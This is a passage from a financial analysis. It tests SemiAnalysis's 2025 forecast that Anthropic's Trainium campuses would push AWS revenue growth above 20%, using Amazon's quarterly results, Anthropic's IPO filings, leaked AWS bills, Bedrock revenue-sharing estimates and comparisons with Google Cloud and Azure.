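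There is good evidence that Anthropic influences the design. Amazon says engineers from the two companies communicate almost daily, on everything from fine-tuning software to the architecture of future chips. Both companies have an interest in advertising the partnership, but SemiAnalysis later gave more convincing examples. Amazon built most Trainium2 systems in the 64-chip version because Anthropic's models needed large groups of linked chips for inference. It also delayed until mid-2026 a software mode that presents the whole chip as a single device. Ordinary researchers wanted this mode, but it wasn't a priority for Anthropic, whose engineers prefer to control the parts of the chip directly.

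In April 2026 Anthropic extended its commitment to the chips, agreeing to spend more than $100 billion on AWS technology over ten years in return for up to 5 GW of capacity. The deal covers Trainium2 through Trainium4, with an option on later generations. Anthropic expected nearly 1 GW of Trainium2 and Trainium3 capacity to come into use by the end of 2026. Amazon also invested another $5 billion in Anthropic and offered up to $20 billion more if the partnership meets commercial milestones.

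Even so, Trainium also serves customers other than Anthropic. Amazon says its work with Anthropic benefits other AWS customers, more than 100,000 of whom use Trainium, and it runs most of Bedrock's inference on the chips. *The Everything Store Now Sells Annapurna Silicon* (Xie, Ahmad and Chu, 2026) reports that Amazon will start selling Trainium3 for use outside AWS in 2027.

Anthropic also doesn't rely on Trainium alone. Its amended IPO filing commits it to paying Google at least $121.3 billion, Amazon $110 billion and Microsoft $44.9 billion, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). Anthropic owes these sums whether or not it uses the capacity. One of its agreements with Google covers up to a million TPUs and more than a gigawatt, according to *Anthropic, Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors).

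Anthropic has also agreed to rent Nvidia chips from SpaceX for up to $120.5 billion through 2029 (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). That commitment is looser, because either company can end it on 90 days' notice (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026, *Anthropic, Amended*). Forlini also described software that Anthropic spent years building to spread its work across Trainium, TPUs, and Nvidia and AMD chips. The software lowers costs and makes Anthropic less dependent on any one supplier, including Amazon.

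None of this contradicts the 2025 report outright, since SemiAnalysis expected Anthropic to keep using TPUs and Nvidia chips. But "custom" was too strong a word for a chip that Amazon rents to many customers and will soon sell to others. Anthropic is better described as the lead customer, with unusual influence over the design. SemiAnalysis also thought Anthropic and Google DeepMind would be the only AI labs able to design chips and models together in the near future, but by November 2026 Chen and colleagues' benchmark included a chip from OpenAI.

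### Training Claude and serving it

The September 2025 report was clearly wrong to say that training was the "sole purpose" of the three campuses. In April 2026 Anthropic said it was using its Trainium2 chips "to train and serve Claude". Amazon said that Anthropic uses Project Rainier in particular both to train models and to run them for customers.

The training-only claim may have briefly been true of the first buildings, but it fit poorly with SemiAnalysis's other work. In December 2024, Patel and colleagues expected most Trainium2 chips to go to inference because the chip was unproven in training. In October 2026, Chen and Patel similarly said that Trainium had historically been great for inference but poorly suited to research training, in which scientists constantly change the model and need software that can keep up.

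The error barely weakens the argument about bandwidth, because generating a rollout and generating an answer for a customer place similar demands on a chip. Hardware that suits one should suit the other. Anthropic can switch the same Trainium2 chips between the two uses as its needs change, and AWS can charge for both.

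## The revenue forecast against Amazon's accounts

AWS revenue grew 20.2% in the third quarter of 2025, passing 20% for the first time since 2022. SemiAnalysis had forecast that this would happen by the end of the year, and it happened a quarter sooner. The growth rate kept rising, and a year later it had nearly doubled.

The table uses figures from Amazon's quarterly releases, except for revenue in the second quarter of 2026, which is calculated from growth of about 37%. The last column shows the increase over the same quarter a year earlier.

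| Quarter | AWS revenue | Year-on-year growth | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2025 | $29.3 billion | 17% | $4.2 billion |
| Q2 2025 | $30.9 billion | 17.5% | $4.6 billion |
| Q3 2025 | $33.0 billion | 20.2% | $5.6 billion |
| Q4 2025 | $35.6 billion | 24% | $6.8 billion |
| Q1 2026 | $37.6 billion | 28% | $8.3 billion |
| Q2 2026 | about $42.3 billion | about 37% | about $11.4 billion |
| Q3 2026 | $46.0 billion | 39% | $13.0 billion |

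AWS's latest growth rate, 39%, is its fastest in nearly five years, according to Bishop (2026), *AWS growth hits 39%, its fastest in nearly five years*. Amazon's Andy Jassy expects growth of more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028.

AWS first crossed the forecast's 20% growth threshold in the third quarter of 2025, when its revenue was about $64 million above the $32.94 billion it needed. In the fourth quarter the margin was about $1 billion, so the forecast's accuracy doesn't depend on the narrow third-quarter result.

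Revenue growth had picked up slightly before the report appeared, from 16.9% in the first quarter of 2025 to 17.5% in the second. Amazon published the second figure at the end of July, around the time SemiAnalysis sent its forecast to clients. The rise was too small to establish a trend, and SemiAnalysis forecast a much larger increase.

The timing is a bigger problem for SemiAnalysis's explanation. When the report came out, the third quarter had less than four weeks left, and SemiAnalysis thought the new campuses were still earning almost nothing. AWS growth therefore passed 20% in a quarter when, by SemiAnalysis's own account, the main cause had barely begun to add revenue.

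### What Anthropic paid Amazon

In October 2025 Zitron, a technology writer who is very critical of AI companies' finances, published Anthropic's monthly AWS bills from January 2024 to September 2025 in *This Is How Much Anthropic and Cursor Spend On Amazon Web Services*. The figures came from an anonymous source with direct knowledge of the billing. They cover everything Anthropic bought from AWS, including storage, and are the cash it paid after discounts and credits.

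The next table adds up the bills by quarter and compares them with AWS's growth. If AWS earned $100 a year ago and Anthropic now pays it $3 more than it did then, Anthropic has contributed 3 percentage points of growth.

| Quarter | Anthropic's AWS bill | Increase in a year | Points of AWS growth from Anthropic | Points from everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2025 | $610 million | $422 million | 1.7 | 15.2 |
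| Q2 2025 | $830 million | $527 million | 2.0 | 15.5 |
| Q3 2025 | $1,226 million | $850 million | 3.1 | 17.1 |

If the bills are right, AWS wouldn't have passed 20% growth in the third quarter without Anthropic's extra spending. Anthropic's bill rose by $135 million between August and September alone, about twice the amount by which AWS cleared the threshold. SemiAnalysis was right that Anthropic could make the difference, but other customers supplied 85% of the year's growth and about 60% of the acceleration between the second and third quarters.

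Anthropic's IPO filing gives the company's total spending on compute and infrastructure, which can be used to check Zitron's figures for its AWS bills. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reports a total of $2.334 billion for the first half of 2025. Sacra's *Anthropic*, a profile by a firm that researches private companies, reports $4.381 billion for the first nine months, from the amended filing. On Zitron's figures, AWS received 62% of the total in the first half and 60% in the third quarter. That leaves a plausible 40% or so for Google and other suppliers, which fits SemiAnalysis's view that Google received a large share.

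Zitron's data stop before the fourth quarter, which matters most for a forecast about the end of 2025. Dina (2026), in *'We must pay Google the difference'*, puts Anthropic's compute cost for the whole year at $7.33 billion, which leaves about $2.95 billion for the last three months. Anthropic's AWS bill in the same quarter a year earlier was $492 million. AWS's revenue was $1 billion more than 20% growth would have produced. For the increase in Anthropic's bill to account for all of that, AWS needed to receive about 52% of Anthropic's compute spending that quarter. If AWS kept its earlier share of about 60%, then it would again have grown less than 20% without the increase.

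None of this shows which data centers Anthropic was paying for. Zitron attributes the September jump to heavy users of Claude and perhaps the training of new models, and the published totals don't separate spending on Trainium chips from other spending. Jassy's comments on the third quarter provide limited evidence. He called Trainium2 a multibillion-dollar business that had grown 150% since the previous quarter. If "multibillion" means at least $2 billion a year, Trainium2's quarterly revenue rose by at least $300 million, while Anthropic's AWS bill rose by $396 million. The two increases are similar enough to suggest that much of Anthropic's new spending went to Trainium2.

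Anthropic's rent for its roughly 500,000 chips in Indiana is private, but at an assumed $1 per chip-hour it would be about $1.1 billion a quarter. That would add nearly 4 percentage points to AWS's year-over-year growth in the fourth quarter, enough to count as the "meaningful" contribution SemiAnalysis expected.

Some of this money had come from Amazon. Anthropic paid AWS about $4.0 billion over the 21 months that Zitron covers. Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic by the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026). AWS counts Anthropic's payments as revenue like any other customer's, so its growth rate doesn't show whether Anthropic paid with money it earned from Claude or money that Amazon invested.

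Anthropic's future payments to AWS are more certain. Its $110 billion commitment, spread evenly over ten years, would be $2.75 billion a quarter, about 6% of AWS's revenue in the third quarter of 2026.

### How much of the growth came from AI

SemiAnalysis's later estimates also suggest that most of AWS's growth came from outside AI. In May 2026 Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues estimated that AI made up 10% of AWS revenue in the first quarter of that year, up from 2% two years earlier. Ten percent of that quarter's revenue was about $3.8 billion. AWS's quarterly revenue had risen by $8.3 billion from a year earlier, so AI could explain at most 45% of the increase, and only if AWS had earned nothing from AI the year before.

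AWS already had some AI revenue in the first quarter of 2025, when Anthropic alone paid it $610 million. If nearly all of that counts as AI revenue, the maximum share of AWS's growth that could have come from AI falls to about 38%, and at least 17 of the 28 percentage points would have come from its other business.

AI may still have pushed AWS's growth above 20%. On these estimates, growth without AI would have been below 20% if AI revenue a year earlier was less than about $1.3 billion, or 4.4% of AWS's total. SemiAnalysis doesn't give AI revenue for that earlier period in the public text. The estimate may also understate how much AI companies contribute, because they buy ordinary processors and storage as well as AI chips. SemiAnalysis says Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all have large deals for Amazon's own general-purpose processors.

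Anthropic's share of AWS's AI revenue is less clear. *AI's Circular Psychosis*, from Zitron's newsletter Where's Your Ed At, cites The Information's finding that OpenAI and Anthropic supply 70% to 80% of the big clouds' AI revenue. If AWS was typical, the two companies together supplied $2.6 billion to $3.0 billion of its AI revenue in that quarter.

Anthropic's own accounts set a separate limit on how much of AWS's growth its compute could explain. Its compute expense across all suppliers was $5.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026, equal to about half of that quarter's rise in AWS revenue, but the fair comparison is with the increase in that expense. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*, quotes the filing as saying that compute and infrastructure costs had grown 300% in a year, which implies an increase of $4.2 billion from about $1.4 billion. Even if all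 of that increase had gone to AWS, it would explain only about 37% of the rise in AWS revenue. If AWS received 60% of it, as in 2025, the figure would be 22%.

The ceiling is imperfect because Anthropic's compute expense covers the machines it uses at AWS but not everything it pays AWS. Cloud providers also keep a share of the revenue when they sell Claude to their customers. Anthropic records that share under sales and marketing, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*.

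The clouds' cut could be large. EconoTimes reports that sales through their marketplaces provided 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026. If the share was the same in the second quarter, those sales came to about $5.5 billion that quarter. At an illustrative rate of 25%, the three clouds' cut would be $1.4 billion. If all of it went to AWS, the ceiling would rise from 37% to about 49%.

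By the third quarter of 2026, the method is of very little use. Anthropic's compute expense had risen by $7.8 billion in a year, to $9.9 billion, compared with a $13.0 billion increase at AWS. But Sacra notes that Anthropic had bought $5 billion of expensive short-term compute, and by then it was renting from several other suppliers.

### How Bedrock pays AWS

When a company buys Claude through Bedrock, AWS sends the bill but Anthropic is the seller. If the customer pays $100, Anthropic records $100 of revenue. AWS records only its fee for the computers that ran the model and its share of the sale. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues understand the contract to include a flat infrastructure fee, a revenue share and terms that apply when sales pass certain levels.

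The percentage is private, but Zitron cites a report by The Information that Anthropic had told some investors it paid Amazon a much higher share than the 20% OpenAI paid Microsoft. Zinner (2026) reports in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* that Amazon also holds $6.2 billion of loans to Anthropic, and may choose to recover them by withholding money it owes Anthropic under some of their commercial agreements.

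This arrangement is riskier for AWS than renting out a building full of chips, because no customer has committed to paying for the capacity for years. It can also be far more profitable. SemiAnalysis estimated that Anthropic's sales through Bedrock ran at about $26 million per megawatt in the first quarter of 2026, which would give AWS an operating margin of about 55% on those sales. AWS's overall operating margin was about 39% in the third quarter.

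Anthropic's growth explains why a share of its sales became so valuable to Amazon. Anthropic's revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was almost 15 times what it had been a year earlier, while its compute costs had only quadrupled. If Amazon had only rented compute to Anthropic, it would have benefited from the rise in compute spending, but a share of sales let it benefit from the much faster rise in revenue too.

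SemiAnalysis changed its explanation of AWS's growth accordingly. In September 2025, Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues expected three training campuses to lift that growth, and listed Bedrock among the parts of Amazon's AI business "beyond Anthropic". By May 2026, they thought at least 80% to 90% of Bedrock's customers used Anthropic's models. They credited Bedrock with 30% of the year's increase in AWS's gross profit, although it brought in 4% of revenue. They also expected it to add 9 points to AWS's growth in the second quarter of 2026.

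The two explanations are partly compatible. The May report is mainly about profit margins, and Bedrock also needs data centers. SemiAnalysis argued that Amazon could sell so much Claude because it had built more capacity than other clouds. The change still matters because in the new explanation, AWS benefits from what Claude's users spend as well as from what Anthropic spends on training.

For 2025, the original explanation fits better than the revised one. Bedrock's revenue was running at about $5.5 billion a year in early 2026, or $1.4 billion a quarter, after growing 170% in the first quarter and 60% in the one before. Those figures imply revenue of about $0.5 billion in the fourth quarter of 2025 and $0.3 billion in the third. Anthropic's direct AWS bill in that third quarter was about four times Bedrock's revenue. The May report also overstates Bedrock's role at one point, when it calls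 selling model use the dominant share of Amazon's AI business. It estimated that share at 37% for the latest quarter and forecast 53% for the next.

### Google Cloud and Azure

If demand for cloud computing was rising everywhere, AWS's growth might have passed 20% without any new campuses. Of the other two large clouds, only Google Cloud grew faster over the same period. Between the second and fourth quarters of 2025, its growth rose from 32% to 48%, according to Alphabet's results, while AWS's rose from 17.5% to 24%. Azure's growth stayed at 39%, according to Microsoft's results. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues put Google Cloud's growth above 60% in the first quarter of 2026.

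Azure's steady growth rate is evidence against an industry-wide rise that helped every cloud equally. It is weak evidence about demand, though, because Microsoft said at the time that customers wanted more capacity than it had. Google Cloud is a poor comparison because Anthropic was one of its biggest AI customers, so Anthropic's growth was raising revenue at both Google Cloud and AWS. SemiAnalysis suspects that Google Cloud's results also included one-off royalties on TPU chips sold to Anthropic.

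AWS's other customers are a better guide. Their contribution to growth rose from 15.5 to 17.1 percentage points between the second and third quarters of 2025, which suggests that demand was improving well beyond Anthropic. Some of those customers were buying Claude, though. The coding company Cursor's monthly AWS bill, for example, rose from $1.5 million in January to $12.9 million in September 2025, and Zitron believes part of that was for Anthropic's models.

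### The claim to have called it first

In May 2026 SemiAnalysis wrote that it had been the first to see the change coming, "when all the market was labelling them as an AI loser". Its forecast, which included a number and a deadline, did go against the prevailing view, and Amazon's accounts confirmed it. It is much harder to establish whether anyone else made the same forecast earlier.

SemiAnalysis sells forecasts like this one to investors, so it has an incentive to remind readers of its successes and not its failures. One correct forecast is weak evidence of how often the firm is right. A fair judgment would require a full list of its forecasts, including those only clients saw.

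That objection doesn't affect the result, which anyone can check against Amazon's revenue. It is a stronger objection to the explanation, because a detailed account of one customer, three campuses and one line of chips would sell more subscriptions to data on those subjects than an account of generally improving cloud demand.

### What the growth cost

The public forecast covered revenue but not the cost of producing it. Free cash flow is the cash a business generates from its operations minus its net spending on property and equipment. Amazon's was minus $42.4 billion in the year to September 2026, compared with plus $14.8 billion the year before, according to Newsroom America's *Amazon Posts Record 13.9% Operating Margin as AWS Sales Jump 39%* (2026). Cash from operations rose 29%, to $168.3 billion, but net spending on property and equipment rose by $94.8 billion, to about $211 billion.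 Amazon said most of the extra spending was for AI.

That spending is more than AWS's entire revenue over the same year, about $161 billion. The comparison is harsh, since the spending includes Amazon's warehouses and the data centers should earn money for years. Profits look much healthier than cash flow because Amazon spreads the cost of its servers over about five years. AWS's operating profit rose from $11.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $17.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, but Amazon has yet to deduct most of the cost of the newest equipment from its profits.

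Amazon has also made large paper gains on its stake in Anthropic, including $16.8 billion in the first quarter of 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts*). These gains don't count toward AWS revenue or pay for buildings, and they make Amazon's overall profit harder to interpret. Net income fell slightly in the third quarter of 2026, mainly, Amazon said, because the same quarter of 2025 had included a $9.5 billion gain on Anthropic. Earnings per share missed analysts' estimates, and Amazon's shares fell more than 7% in after-hours trading on the day it announced that AWS had grown 39%.
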